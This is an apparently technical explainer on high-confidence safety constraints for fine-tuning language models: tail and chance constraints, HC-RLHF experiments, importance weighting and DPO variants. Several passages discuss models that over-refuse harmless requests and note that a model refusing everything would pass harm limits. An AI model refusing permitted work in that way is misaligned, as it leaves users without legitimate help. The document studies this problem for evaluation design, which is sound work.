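Even if zero has a clear meaning, a limit on the average harm score can permit a lot of harm. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves this for nonnegative scores. If the limit is μ, scores above a higher level $c$ are unacceptable, and α is any fraction for which $\alpha c<\mu$, then some distribution of harm has an average of at most μ even though at least a fraction α of cases exceed $c$. One such distribution gives a fraction α of the cases a score slightly above $c$ and the rest a score of zero.

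For example, suppose the limit on average harm is 0.5 and the unacceptable level is 5. A model with a harm of 5.5 on 9% of prompts and zero on the others has an average of 0.495, which meets the limit. A model with a harm of 490 on one prompt in 1,000 and zero on the others also meets it, with an average of 0.49.

Limiting the average still provides some protection if harm is never negative, because at most 10% of cases can reach 5 without pushing the average above 0.5. The costs in Safe RLHF can be negative, however, so very harmless answers can offset harmful ones. A model with a cost of +5 on 40% of its answers and −5 on the other 60% has an average cost of −1, so it satisfies "average cost at most zero" even though 40% of its answers are harmful.

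Under a limit on the harm rate, each answer counts as 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't, so a good answer can't make up for a bad one. The values have a known range, and the limit is easy to understand. But a mildly rude reply counts as much as instructions for making a weapon.

A tail constraint takes severity into account by limiting the average cost of the worst responses. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR). At a level $q$ of 95%, it is the average cost of the worst 5% of responses. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) gives the formal definition:

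$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(C)=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{1-q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-\eta)\big]\Big\}$$

The minimum occurs when η is the $q$-quantile, the cost that a share $q$ of responses stay at or below. The three measures can disagree completely, as these invented models show:

| Model | Costs of its responses | Average cost | Harm rate | Average of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 on 90%, +1 on 10% | −1.70 | 10% | +1.0 |
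| B | −2 on 99%, +20 on 1% | −1.78 | 1% | +2.4 |
| C | −0.5 on all | −0.50 | 0% | −0.5 |

Model B has the best average and the worst tail. Model C never gives a harmful answer but has the worst average.

CVaR isn't an average of one number per response, because it involves a minimum over η, but it fits the safety test if the developer chooses η from the candidate data and keeps it fixed. Each safety prompt then contributes $\eta+\max(0,C-\eta)/(1-q)$, minus the limit. The expected value of these numbers is at least CVaR minus the limit for any η, so a model that passes has satisfied the tail constraint at the chosen confidence. A poor choice of η only makes the test harder to pass.

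However, the estimate is noisy because, at the 95% level, only about 200 of 4,000 responses exceed η, and the formula multiplies each excess by 20. One extreme response can dominate the result, which makes the t bound's assumption of a normally distributed average less reliable.

The user also has to choose the CVaR level. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), which trains one model to operate at many levels, leaves this choice open. It reports that people usually set the level from regulation or by trying several values. It also suggests asking reviewers to score several responses to each prompt and averaging the worst scores. That would measure how badly a model can answer a given prompt, whereas the table above pools the responses to all prompts.

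### Comparing whole distributions

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) want the candidate's costs to be lower than the reference model's at every quantile, including the median and the 99th percentile, rather than on a single chosen measure. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. A model that achieves it is at least as good as the reference on average cost, CVaR and every other measure that averages the quantiles with non-negative weights.

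Full dominance is hard to train for, so the method uses a looser constraint. With $Q(q)$ for the cost at quantile $q$, it requires

$$\int_0^1\max\big(0,\;Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\theta(q)\big)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa$$

This adds up the quantiles where the candidate is better and ignores those where it is worse. Suppose the reference model's cost is always 0, and the candidate is model B from the table. The integral is 1.98, so the candidate meets a requirement of κ = 1 even though its worst answers have a cost of 20. The paper acknowledges that a positive value doesn't certify dominance. A safety test for dominance would have to limit the quantiles where the candidate is worse.

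Comparing distributions also brings back the problem with $b(x)$. Suppose two prompts are equally likely, and the candidate's costs on them are 2 and 0 while the reference model's are 0 and 2. The two distributions are identical. Adding 10 to every cost on the first prompt gives the candidate costs of 12 and 0 and the reference 10 and 2, so the candidate now has the worse tail. Adding 10 on the second prompt instead gives the reference the worse tail. The difference between the averages is zero in all three cases. A relative constraint therefore removes prompt-dependent shifts if it uses average differences, but not if it compares pooled quantiles.

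### A chance constraint for training

A chance constraint limits how often something exceeds a threshold. A limit on the harm rate is one example. Entesari and Fazlyab use another to preserve a model's safety while developers fine-tune it for a new task. They start with stored prompts $\tilde x$ and safe answers $\tilde y$, and measure how much less likely the new model is to give each answer than the reference model was:

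$$\Delta(\tilde x,\tilde y)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tilde y\mid\tilde x)-\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid\tilde x)$$

The constraint allows this loss of probability to exceed a threshold $c$ on at most a fraction α of examples:

$$\Pr\big(\Delta(\tilde x,\tilde y)\le c\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

The fraction α plays the same part as the limit on a harm rate, and it is separate from δ.

Training can't use the fraction directly. Each example counts as either 0 or 1, so a small change to the model usually leaves the count unchanged and gives training no direction to follow. Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count with a smoother quantity that is never smaller:

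$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\;1+k(\Delta_i-c)\big)\le\alpha$$

Every example above the threshold adds at least 1 to the sum, so a model that satisfies this inequality also satisfies the original limit on the $n$ stored examples. The number $k$ controls how steeply the penalty rises.

Their main experiments used $c=0.1$, $k=10$ and α = 0.05. With these values, each term simplifies to $\max(0,10\Delta_i)$, and the constraint requires the average loss, counting gains as zero, to be at most 0.005. Among 1,000 examples, a single loss of 5 is enough to reach that maximum, although it affects only 0.1% of them. The constraint is thus much stricter than the 5% limit it replaces. It also limits severity, since setting η to zero in the CVaR formula shows that the worst 5% of losses average at most $0.005/0.05=0.1$.

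The method enforces the constraint on small batches of training data and doesn't compute a confidence bound from held-out examples. It also scores stored answers instead of the model's own. A model could become less likely to use the exact words of a stored refusal and still refuse every time in other words. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest, as future work, applying a reward model to the model's own responses. In a Seldonian algorithm, the smooth version of the constraint could guide candidate selection. The safety test could count harmful answers on new prompts, because it doesn't need a gradient.

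### Several constraints at once

A single limit on the overall harm rate can miss a serious problem in a small category. If 3% of prompts concern self-harm and a model answers 20% of those harmfully, those answers add only 0.6 percentage points to its overall harm rate. A user can set a separate limit for each category, or for each group of users, as long as the safety set contains enough prompts from each.

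A model that refuses everything would pass every harm limit, so there also needs to be a limit on refusals of harmless questions. This limit needs its own set of prompts, since refusing is often the right response to a dangerous prompt. *MultiRisk* (2025) also combined different kinds of limits, though for a method that sets thresholds on scores. Its language-model example had two limits on harmfulness and one on uncertainty, each with its own allowance, and the method stayed within all three over a wide range of allowances.

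Each constraint $g_i$ has its own $\delta_i$, so an arbitrary algorithm's chance of breaking at least one constraint could be as high as the sum of the $\delta_i$. With 14 categories of harm and a $\delta_i$ of 5% for each, that would be 70%.

An algorithm that tests one candidate and requires it to pass every test has a much better guarantee. Its chance of returning a model that breaks any constraint is at most the largest $\delta_i$, which is 5% in the example. This is because it can return a candidate that breaks constraint $j$ only if the candidate wrongly passes test $j$, which happens with probability at most $\delta_j$, and requiring the candidate to pass the other tests as well can't make this more likely. Thomas and colleagues split δ in half when their regression algorithm had to satisfy two conditions at once, which is valid but more cautious than the accept-or-reject decision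 requires.

The chance of rejecting a good model grows with the number of constraints. If an acceptable model passes each of 14 independent tests 95% of the time, it passes all of them only 49% of the time. Tests on the same responses wouldn't be independent, but the chance of rejection would still grow, so it makes sense to reserve constraints for the harms that matter most. In the insulin problem, Thomas and colleagues treat low blood sugar as a constraint. They suggest that the objective could include the lesser harm of injecting too much insulin over many years, where the algorithm may trade it off against other goals.

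### A complete constraint for a medical model

Suppose a hypothetical service answers patients' medical questions. Its developer draws 4,000 questions at random from the previous six months, with at most one per patient so that the results are close to independent. From the same period, the developer also draws 1,000 questions that clinicians have marked as urgent and 1,000 that they consider safe to answer. The developer uses none of these questions for training or for choosing the candidate.

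The candidate answers each question once, with the same instructions and temperature that the service will use. Three clinicians read each answer without knowing which model wrote it, and the majority decides. For harmful advice, let $h(x,y)$ be 1 if most of the clinicians believe that following the answer could injure the patient, and 0 otherwise. The first constraint is

$$g_1(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[h(x,y)\big]-0.01\le 0,\qquad\delta_1=0.05$$

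The other constraints have the same form and the same δ:

| What counts as a failure | Questions | Limit | Most failures that still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice that could injure the patient | 4,000 from all patients | 1% | 29 |
| Advice that could cause death or permanent injury | The same 4,000 | 0.1% | 0 |
| Not telling the patient to seek urgent care | 1,000 urgent | 2% | 12 |
| Refusing to answer | 1,000 safe to answer | 5% | 38 |

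The developer returns the candidate only if it passes all four tests, and otherwise reports NSF. The risk of returning a model that exceeds any of the limits is then at most 5%.

The last column uses the exact bound for yes-or-no results. Hoeffding's inequality would be useless for the first two rows, because its margin of 1.9 percentage points for 4,000 questions exceeds their limits of 1% and 0.1%. Like Hoeffding's inequality, the exact bound doesn't assume normality, so the algorithm is Seldonian rather than quasi-Seldonian.

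The limit on the gravest errors serves the same purpose as a tail constraint, but nobody has to put a number on how much worse death is than a rash. It is also the hardest limit to pass. A model that made such an error once in 5,000 answers would have an error rate one-fifth of the limit, but it would still fail the test 55% of the time, because a single grave error among the 4,000 test answers leads to rejection.

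## How has the method been applied to RLHF, and what did the experiments show?

In June 2025, Chittepu and colleagues published HC-RLHF (high-confidence safe RLHF), the first Seldonian algorithm for preference-trained language models. It trains a candidate model much as Safe RLHF does, but with an extra margin below the harm limit, and then tests it on 4,000 held-out prompts. Every candidate passed in the 30 runs meant to check the guarantee, so the results are more informative about the training than about the test.

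### From logged data to fresh responses

Earlier Seldonian reinforcement learning had to judge a new policy without trying it. A company that wants to change how its website chooses advertisements has records of what visitors did under the old policy, but trying out a bad new policy would lose money. In 2015, Thomas and colleagues therefore estimated a new policy's performance from the old policy's records. They gave each record a weight, which for a language model would be

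$$w(x,y)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j})}$$

The weight of each logged response is the new model's probability of writing it divided by the old model's, so a response that the new model is twice as likely to write counts double. Multiplying the harm of each response by its weight gives an unbiased estimate of the new model's average harm, as long as the old model could have written anything that the new one can.

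Long responses make these weights unusable. If the new model is 5% more likely to choose each token of a 200-token response, the weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. The weights average 1 over the old model's responses, so at most one logged response in 17,000 can have a weight that large. A log of 4,000 responses would probably contain none, and if it did contain one, that response would largely determine the estimate.

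A ratio of 1.05 at every token is an extreme case, because the ratios normally vary in both directions. If they instead vary independently around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average squared weight for a 200-token response is $1.04^{200}$, or about 2,550. A common rule of thumb divides the number of responses by the average squared weight, which makes 4,000 logged responses worth one or two fresh ones. With a standard deviation of 0.05, they are worth about 2,400 fresh responses, but only about 330 if the responses are 1,000 tokens long. Reweighting can work when the new model is almost the same as the old one and its responses are short.

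The same problem arises in training, when a developer reuses responses from a slightly older version of a model. *VESPO* (2026) notes that the variance of the weights grows exponentially with response length, which makes plain reweighting impractical. One remedy is to take the geometric mean of the token ratios, so that long responses no longer get extreme weights. But *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the resulting weights are biased. Some bias is often acceptable in training, but not in the safety test, whose proof requires unbiased estimates.

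Errors from reweighting would also be more dangerous when limiting harm than they were in Thomas and colleagues' 2015 work, which sought a lower bound on performance. A sample usually misses the rare records with huge weights, so its average tends to be too low, which makes a lower bound more cautious. In their simulations with a similarly skewed distribution, the t-test's 95% bound failed less than 5% of the time when samples were small. With an upper bound on harm, however, an average that is too low lets harmful models pass. A developer could instead put a lower bound on the share of harmless answers, but that estimate would often be far too low, and good models would fail.

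*Conformal Policy Control* keeps the reweighting but starts from a policy known to be safe and caps the ratio of the new policy's probability for any action to the safe policy's. The cap keeps the weights small enough for the safe policy's records to be informative, and those records also determine how high the cap can be. This is useful when trying an untested policy could do damage.

A chatbot's developer can usually avoid that problem by running the new model on the held-out prompts and scoring its answers in private, where even terrible answers harm nobody. Each response sampled from the new model has a weight of 1, regardless of its length or how far the new model has moved from the old one. An agent that sends email or spends money would need a simulated environment.

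Scores become scarce, because a fresh response has none until someone or something judges it, whereas the logged records came with outcomes such as whether a visitor clicked. In the medical example above, three clinicians read each of 4,000 answers. At two minutes per reading, those 12,000 readings take 400 hours, and the next candidate would need another 400 because its answers would be new. HC-RLHF avoids this work by scoring responses with its cost model, which training also used to reduce harm.

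### Which training stages must not see the safety set

A language model reaches its final form through several stages, and letting the safety prompts into any of them would undermine the guarantee:

| Stage | What goes wrong if it uses the safety prompts |
|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | The model learns good answers to those prompts in particular |
| Training the reward and cost models | Their scores become more accurate on those prompts than on new ones |
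| Reinforcement learning | The model reduces its cost on those prompts more than on new ones |
| Choosing training settings or a version of the model | The developer may pick a version that did well on those prompts by luck |
| Choosing the temperature, instructions or filters | Luck can enter in the same way after training has ended |

The last row matters for methods that don't change the language model's parameters. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) choose among a fixed model's responses by their reward minus λ times their cost, and set λ using a small set of calibration prompts. In a Seldonian algorithm, choosing λ would be part of candidate selection, so those prompts could not be reused in the safety test.

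HC-RLHF splits a dataset of prompts and uses reward and cost models that are already trained. Its description doesn't state whether the comparisons used to train those models excluded the safety prompts. If safety prompts were included, the costs in the safety test are not the independent, unbiased estimates that the proof requires. The effect may be small, since the cost model would have been trained on other models' answers to those prompts and not the candidate's.

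Safety-test data can also leak into training in two other ways that are easy to miss. A preference dataset often has several comparisons for the same prompt, so a random split of the comparisons would put many prompts on both sides. With ten comparisons per prompt and 5% of comparisons held out, nearly every safety prompt would also appear in the training data, so the developer has to split by prompt. A public dataset may also be in the model's pre-training text, and the developer can't remove it from there. Collecting the safety prompts after training, from the same kind of users, avoids both problems.

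### How HC-RLHF trains a candidate

Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned three open models, Qwen2 (1.5 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 (about 3 billion each), on Alpaca, a public set of instructions with example answers. Then they trained a reward model and a cost model on BeaverTails, a public dataset with separate human comparisons for helpfulness and harmfulness. They did not use the safety labels that would set the cost model's zero point.

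Training then solves

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde r(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\hat\mu+K(\delta)\,\hat s\le\tau$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the reward minus the KL penalty, and $\hat\mu$ and $\hat s$ are the estimated average and standard deviation of the candidate's costs. Safe RLHF's constraint lacks the term with $K(\delta)$, which is the widened margin described earlier.

The earlier figure of about 0.5 for $K(\delta)$ assumes a batch of 128 responses, which is the total across the four GPUs used in the experiments. Each GPU handled 16 prompts with two responses per prompt. If the batch size in the formula means the 32 responses on one GPU, $K(\delta)$ is about 0.97. The published description does not specify which batch size the formula used, so training could have aimed for an average cost about half a standard deviation below the limit or almost a full standard deviation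 below it.

To enforce the constraint, HC-RLHF turns it into an adjustable penalty:

$$\max_\theta\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde r(x,y)\big]-\lambda\big(\hat\mu+K(\delta)\,\hat s-\tau\big)$$

This expression is called the Lagrangian, and λ rises and falls during training as it does in Safe RLHF. For the simpler constraint, which limits only the average cost, the 2026 paper on choosing among a fixed model's responses proves that raising λ never increases the average cost of the best policy, so a search over λ can find the right level. The proof covers ideal policies, and a real training run may overshoot or fall short.

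The standard deviation complicates training because it belongs to a whole set of responses. HC-RLHF uses a policy-gradient method, which samples responses and makes each one more or less likely according to its own score. So the penalty on $\hat s$ has to become a number for each response. Since the variance is $\mathbb{E}[C^2]-\mathbb{E}[C]^2$, differentiating its square root gives the augmented reward

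$$\hat R(x,y)=\tilde r(x,y)-\lambda\,C(x,y)-\lambda K(\delta)\,\frac{C(x,y)^2-2\hat\mu\,C(x,y)}{2\hat s}$$

The numerator of the last term equals $(C-\hat\mu)^2$ minus a constant, so the term penalizes responses whose costs are far from the average in either direction. With $K(\delta)=0.5$, one more point of cost reduces the augmented reward by λ for an average response, by 2λ for a response two standard deviations above the average, and not at all for a response two standard deviations below it. Below that level, reducing the cost further lowers the augmented reward.

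As a result, training discourages a mixture of very good and very bad answers. The model described earlier, with a cost of +5 on 40% of its answers and −5 on the rest, has an average cost of −1, so it satisfies Safe RLHF's constraint with τ = 0. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this weakness of average-cost limits "safety compensation". HC-RLHF reduces it during training. The standard deviation of the model's costs is about 4.9, so with $K(\delta)=0.5$ the value of HC-RLHF's training constraint is about +1.45, and the model violates it. The safety test would still pass this model, because the test's margin for it is only about 0.1.

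In practice, the averages in these formulas have to come from recent responses. Each of the four processors kept its 256 latest costs, and $\hat\mu$ and $\hat s$ were estimated from the pooled 1,024 values. HC-RLHF also reduces noise in the updates by comparing each response's augmented reward with that of the other response to the same prompt, a technique called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO).

### The safety test and its theorem

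After training, the cost model scores the candidate's answers to the 4,000 safety prompts, and the algorithm applies the t bound, whose margin here is about 0.02 standard deviations. The theorem gives the usual Seldonian guarantee for the average cost. It assumes that individual costs are normally distributed, which is stricter than necessary because the average of 4,000 independent costs is approximately normal unless a few extreme costs dominate. The proof also assumes that the safety prompts are independent, that the costs have expected value $g$, and that users will send the same kinds of prompts after release as those in the safety set.

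The printed algorithm leaves τ out of the test. With a limit of −4, a model whose average cost is −2 would therefore pass. The proof contains the same error, since it states that the expected value of the plain cost is $g$. Subtracting τ from every cost corrects both.

The slip probably doesn't affect the published results. The 30-run experiment used τ = 0, where the two versions agree. For the stricter limits, Chittepu and colleagues judged the models on a separate large dataset, using the definition of $g$ that includes τ.

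### How the models compared with Safe RLHF

The trained cost model rated 97% to 99% of the HC-RLHF models' responses as safe, and fewer exceeded the harm threshold than with Safe RLHF. The HC-RLHF models also earned higher rewards. Among prompts that both models answered safely, HC-RLHF had the higher reward 70% of the time for Llama and 92% of the time for the larger Qwen model. These scores come from the same reward and cost models that guided training.

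In a separate comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged pairs of answers to 83 prompts about topics such as crime, privacy and insults. The answers were presented in random order, with instructions to put harmlessness first. GPT-4o-mini also judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately on 100 randomly chosen test prompts.

| Starting model | Judged on | HC-RLHF wins | Ties | Safe RLHF wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
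| Llama 3.2 3B | Overall quality, 83 prompts | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Helpfulness, 100 prompts | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Harmlessness, 100 prompts | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Overall quality, 83 prompts | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Helpfulness, 100 prompts | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Harmlessness, 100 prompts | 49% | 18% | 33% |

HC-RLHF is ahead in every row, but the samples are small. If the two methods were equally good, a helpfulness gap as large as these would appear less than 1% of the time, while a harmlessness gap as large as those observed would appear about 6% of the time for Llama and 10% for Qwen. The evidence that HC-RLHF's models were more helpful is therefore stronger than the evidence that they were less harmful, even though the method's purpose is to limit harm.

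These calculations account for chance in the choice of prompts but not in training, because the comparison used one trained model per method. Chance in training can matter a lot. When Chittepu and colleagues ran the training three times for each method in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, the share of safe responses was 93% with almost no variation for Safe RLHF, but 88% with a standard deviation of ten percentage points for one version of their new method.

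### What 30 runs without a failure show

Chittepu and colleagues checked the guarantee by running HC-RLHF 30 times with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. Each run trained on 1,000 examples resampled from their data. All 30 candidates passed the safety test and met the limit on a large held-out dataset.

With no failures in 30 independent runs, the exact binomial bound puts the failure rate below about 9.5% with 95% confidence. This is just enough to support δ = 0.1, but not δ = 0.05. Resampled datasets can share examples, so 30 of them may be less informative than 30 fresh ones.

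A more serious problem is that the safety test rejected nothing, so the algorithm would have returned the same 30 models without it. The result is evidence that candidate selection produced acceptable models under these conditions, but it doesn't show how often the test would stop an unacceptable one.

The wide training margin made rejections unlikely. In a test with 4,000 prompts and δ = 0.1, a candidate exactly at the limit has a 10% chance of passing, which rises to about 49% at 0.02 standard deviations below the limit and 97% at 0.05. HC-RLHF's training target was at least 0.5 standard deviations below the limit, where failure is practically impossible. A candidate could still miss this target, but missing it by 0.4 standard deviations would hardly have changed its chance of passing.

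The margin didn't need to be so wide. Twice the standard error of an average over 1,024 recent costs is about 0.06 standard deviations. Adding the 0.05 needed to pass the test comfortably gives 0.11, much less than the margin required in training. This estimate ignores that some of the recent costs came from older versions of the model and that the model is fitted to the training prompts, but a margin of 0.15 or 0.2 would have allowed for both.

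The limit was probably easy to meet as well. Chittepu and colleagues report that in their 2026 experiments, which also used Alpaca, BeaverTails and the larger Qwen model, the average cost was already about zero before any preference training. The cost models may differ, but if the same was true in 2025, meeting a limit of τ = 0 required hardly any improvement. Safe RLHF also met that limit in its single trial, without a safety test or an extra margin.

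A developer could check the safety test without training more models. They would collect one model's answers to, say, 100,000 prompts, compute the average cost, and set τ slightly below it, so that the model is just unacceptable. They would then draw 300 random safety sets of 4,000 prompts from the collection and test the model on each. If the t bound works as intended, the model should pass about 30 of these tests or fewer. To check the whole algorithm, the developer would also have to repeat the training with a narrow margin, so that some candidates exceed the limit.

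### Where the improvement may come from

The single trials at five limits, in which Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, also included HC-RLHF. Both methods started from Llama:

| Limit τ on average cost | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF met the limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| HC-RLHF met the limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Safe RLHF trains towards an average cost equal to the limit, so small errors in training can leave the model on either side of it, while HC-RLHF trains towards an average well below the limit. If costs have a standard deviation of 5 and $K(\delta)$ is 0.5, HC-RLHF trains towards −11.5 when the limit is −9. A fair comparison would train Safe RLHF towards −11.5 as well and then check whether it meets −9. The existing models could provide a rough answer, because the Safe RLHF model trained towards −12 may have met the limit of −9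 even though it missed −12. The published table doesn't include that check.

HC-RLHF's stricter target could by itself explain its lower harm, but not its greater helpfulness. Every model that satisfies HC-RLHF's training constraint also satisfies Safe RLHF's, so the best value of the objective (reward minus the KL penalty) can't be higher under HC-RLHF. Either Safe RLHF's training ended well short of the best model its constraint allowed, or HC-RLHF gained reward by moving further from the reference model.

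The training algorithm may be part of the reason. HC-RLHF used RLOO, while the original Safe RLHF used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which needs an additional network to predict rewards. Chittepu and colleagues built on Safe RLHF's public code and describe the safety constraint as the key difference between the methods. They don't state whether they also trained the Safe RLHF baseline with RLOO. If they used PPO instead, the comparison mixes the effects of the constraint and the training algorithm.

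The experiments lack a baseline that runs Safe RLHF with the same training algorithm as HC-RLHF and an equally strict target, then applies the same safety test. This baseline would have the same guarantee as HC-RLHF, because the guarantee doesn't depend on how training produces the candidate. Comparing the two would show whether penalizing the spread of costs helps.

### Later work

No independent replication of HC-RLHF appears to have come out by December 2026. Later papers from the same group describe it as an extension of Safe RLHF and focus on other work.

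In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu and colleagues replaced the limit on average cost with a comparison of cost distributions. Their method has no held-out safety test. They compared it with Safe RLHF and with the model before preference training, but not with HC-RLHF. The new method required an improvement of 10 cost points over a starting average of about zero, so they gave Safe RLHF a matching limit of −10. The comparison in the HC-RLHF experiments lacks this kind of control.

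When Safe RLHF and the new method had similar targets, their results differed modestly. Safe RLHF raised the share of safe responses from 55% to 93%, and the seven versions of the new method reached between 88% and 97%. On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, Safe RLHF won 68% of comparisons with the starting model and lost 12%, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The version of the new method that concentrates on the worst responses won 29% of its comparisons with Safe RLHF, lost 25% and tied the rest. These figures are not direct evidence about HC-RLHF, but they show that Safe RLHF is a stronger baseline when it has a strict target.

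The most similar method with a safety test is POSTPI, which Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025) presented in *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*, two months after HC-RLHF. Thomas and Niekum worked on both methods. POSTPI uses a preference dataset to limit the probability of returning a policy that performs worse than the initial one. Its guarantee is about the true reward behind people's preferences, which nobody observes, whereas HC-RLHF's is about the scores of a trained cost model. Tse and colleagues tested POSTPI in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated control tasks, so its performance on language models is unknown.

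## Can the same test be used with direct preference optimization?

Yes, the same test can be used with DPO. It needs a finished model, prompts that played no part in producing it, and a scorer. The guarantee holds for any method of candidate selection, so it applies whether DPO or reinforcement learning produced the model. However, DPO lacks a way to steer towards a model that will pass. HC-RLHF scores the model's own responses throughout training, but DPO doesn't generate any, so candidate selection has to change.

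### Testing a DPO model

Chittepu and colleagues' pseudocode could mislead a DPO developer because it writes the safety set as pairs $(x_i,y_i)$ of prompts and responses. In HC-RLHF the data are prompts, so $y_i$ has to be the candidate's own response. A DPO dataset already contains responses to every prompt, and a developer who scored those would get the same bound for every candidate, because the stored responses don't depend on the candidate. The developer should keep only the prompts and have the candidate answer them.

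DPO also seems to offer a free scorer. The quantity $s_\theta(x,y)$ takes the place of a reward in the loss, so a developer might check whether the candidate's responses have a higher average $s_\theta$ than the reference model's. They can't have a lower one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[s_\theta]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s_\theta]=\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)\ge 0$$

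Both terms on the right are KL divergences, which are never negative. The candidate would therefore score higher than the reference model after any change, even if it had learned to answer every question harmfully, so the test needs a scorer that is not derived from the candidate.

### How a low loss can coexist with harmful responses

Suppose a user asks how to get back at a noisy neighbour. Response A suggests a calm conversation and response B suggests slashing the neighbour's tyres. Labellers preferred A. Response C, spreading a false rumour, appears nowhere in the data. In this invented example the model can give only these three responses, and β is 1:

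| Model | A (harmless, preferred) | B (harmful, rejected) | C (harmful, not in the data) | DPO loss | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.693 | 60% |
| Model 1 | 90% | 1% | 9% | 0.011 | 10% |
| Model 2 | 9% | 0.1% | 90.9% | 0.011 | 91% |

Both trained models make A 90 times as likely as B. The loss depends only on that ratio, so it is the same for both models. But Model 2 is much more harmful than the reference model. Checking the models on held-out comparisons wouldn't reveal the difference if those comparisons also left out responses like C.

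Ideal training would end near Model 1. If every response had its own adjustable score, DPO would raise A's score, lower B's and leave C's unchanged. But responses share the network's parameters, so when A and B have many words in common, making B less likely can make A less likely too. Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the probability of preferred responses. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) observed a pronounced drop when they trained Google's Gemma-2 with DPO.

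The lost probability doesn't have to go to harmful responses. Cherednichenko and Klypa trained models from eight families on a public safety-preference dataset and tested them on four sets of malicious prompts. DPO was among the best methods at preventing harmful answers, but its models refused more harmless requests and gave worse answers. Some of the lost probability may therefore have gone to refusals. DPO often reduces harm, but a developer has to sample from the model to measure by how much.

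Many alternatives to DPO have the same limitation, because their losses also depend on the model only through $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. Identity preference optimization (IPO), for instance, pulls this difference towards a fixed target so that it can't grow without limit, but it would still give Models 1 and 2 the same loss. In the same experiments, IPO caused few unnecessary refusals but improved safety only slightly.

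Suan, the method that Cherednichenko and Klypa propose, adds a penalty when the probability of either stored response moves away from its value under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Suan}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+1\big)+\beta\sum_{y\in\{y_w,y_l\}}\log\cosh\Big(\tfrac12\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

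They chose the 1 in the first term after trying several values. It reduces the pressure on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. In the neighbour example, the sum in the second term is about 1.3 for Model 1 and 2.6 for Model 2, so Suan would favour Model 1. The formula doesn't include C's harmfulness, so the only reason for this is that Model 1 has stayed closer to the reference model on A and B.

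Suan performed best overall in their experiments, with safety close to DPO's and fewer unnecessary refusals. The comparison somewhat favours Suan, because they tuned its settings and left the other methods at their published defaults.

### Training with plain DPO and then measuring harm

The simplest way to build a candidate is to leave DPO unchanged and measure the model after training. The developer splits the candidate data by prompt into a training set and a selection set, trains the model on the comparisons in the training set, and has it answer the selection prompts. A scorer judges the answers, and the developer uses the results to predict whether the model would pass the safety test. If the developer predicts a failure, they change the training and try again.

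Picking the best of a dozen versions makes the estimate somewhat too favourable, but much less so than training on the selection prompts would.

Changing β is an obvious thing to try, since it is supposed to control how far the model moves from the reference. Cherednichenko and Klypa found that it didn't do this predictably for DPO. At β = 0.01, the quality of a Llama-3.1 model's answers collapsed, so the rate of harmful answers was no longer a useful measure of its safety. Garbled text rarely helps anyone do harm, so a broken model could pass a test that constrains only harm. Selection therefore has to measure helpfulness as well. For Suan, a larger β did keep the model closer to the reference, which makes β easier to search over, though staying close to a harmful reference model isn't safe.

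### Adding safety to the training objective

Plain DPO gives the developer little control over harm, and several variants try to provide more.

SafeDPO adds a label for each stored response, with $h=1$ for unsafe and $h=0$ for safe. If labellers preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, it swaps the two. If both are unsafe, it discards the pair. On what remains, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SafeDPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)-\Delta\,(h_l-h_w)\big)\Big]$$

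When both responses are safe, this is the ordinary DPO loss. When the rejected response is unsafe, the safe response's margin must be larger by Δ to reach the same loss. Discarding pairs removes from training any prompt that drew only unsafe responses, and the model may well need the most improvement on those prompts. The developer would have to add safe responses to them. In Cherednichenko and Klypa's experiments, models trained with SafeDPO, like those trained with DPO, gave few harmful answers, but they refused unnecessarily more often, wrote lower-quality responses and assigned lower probability to preferred responses.

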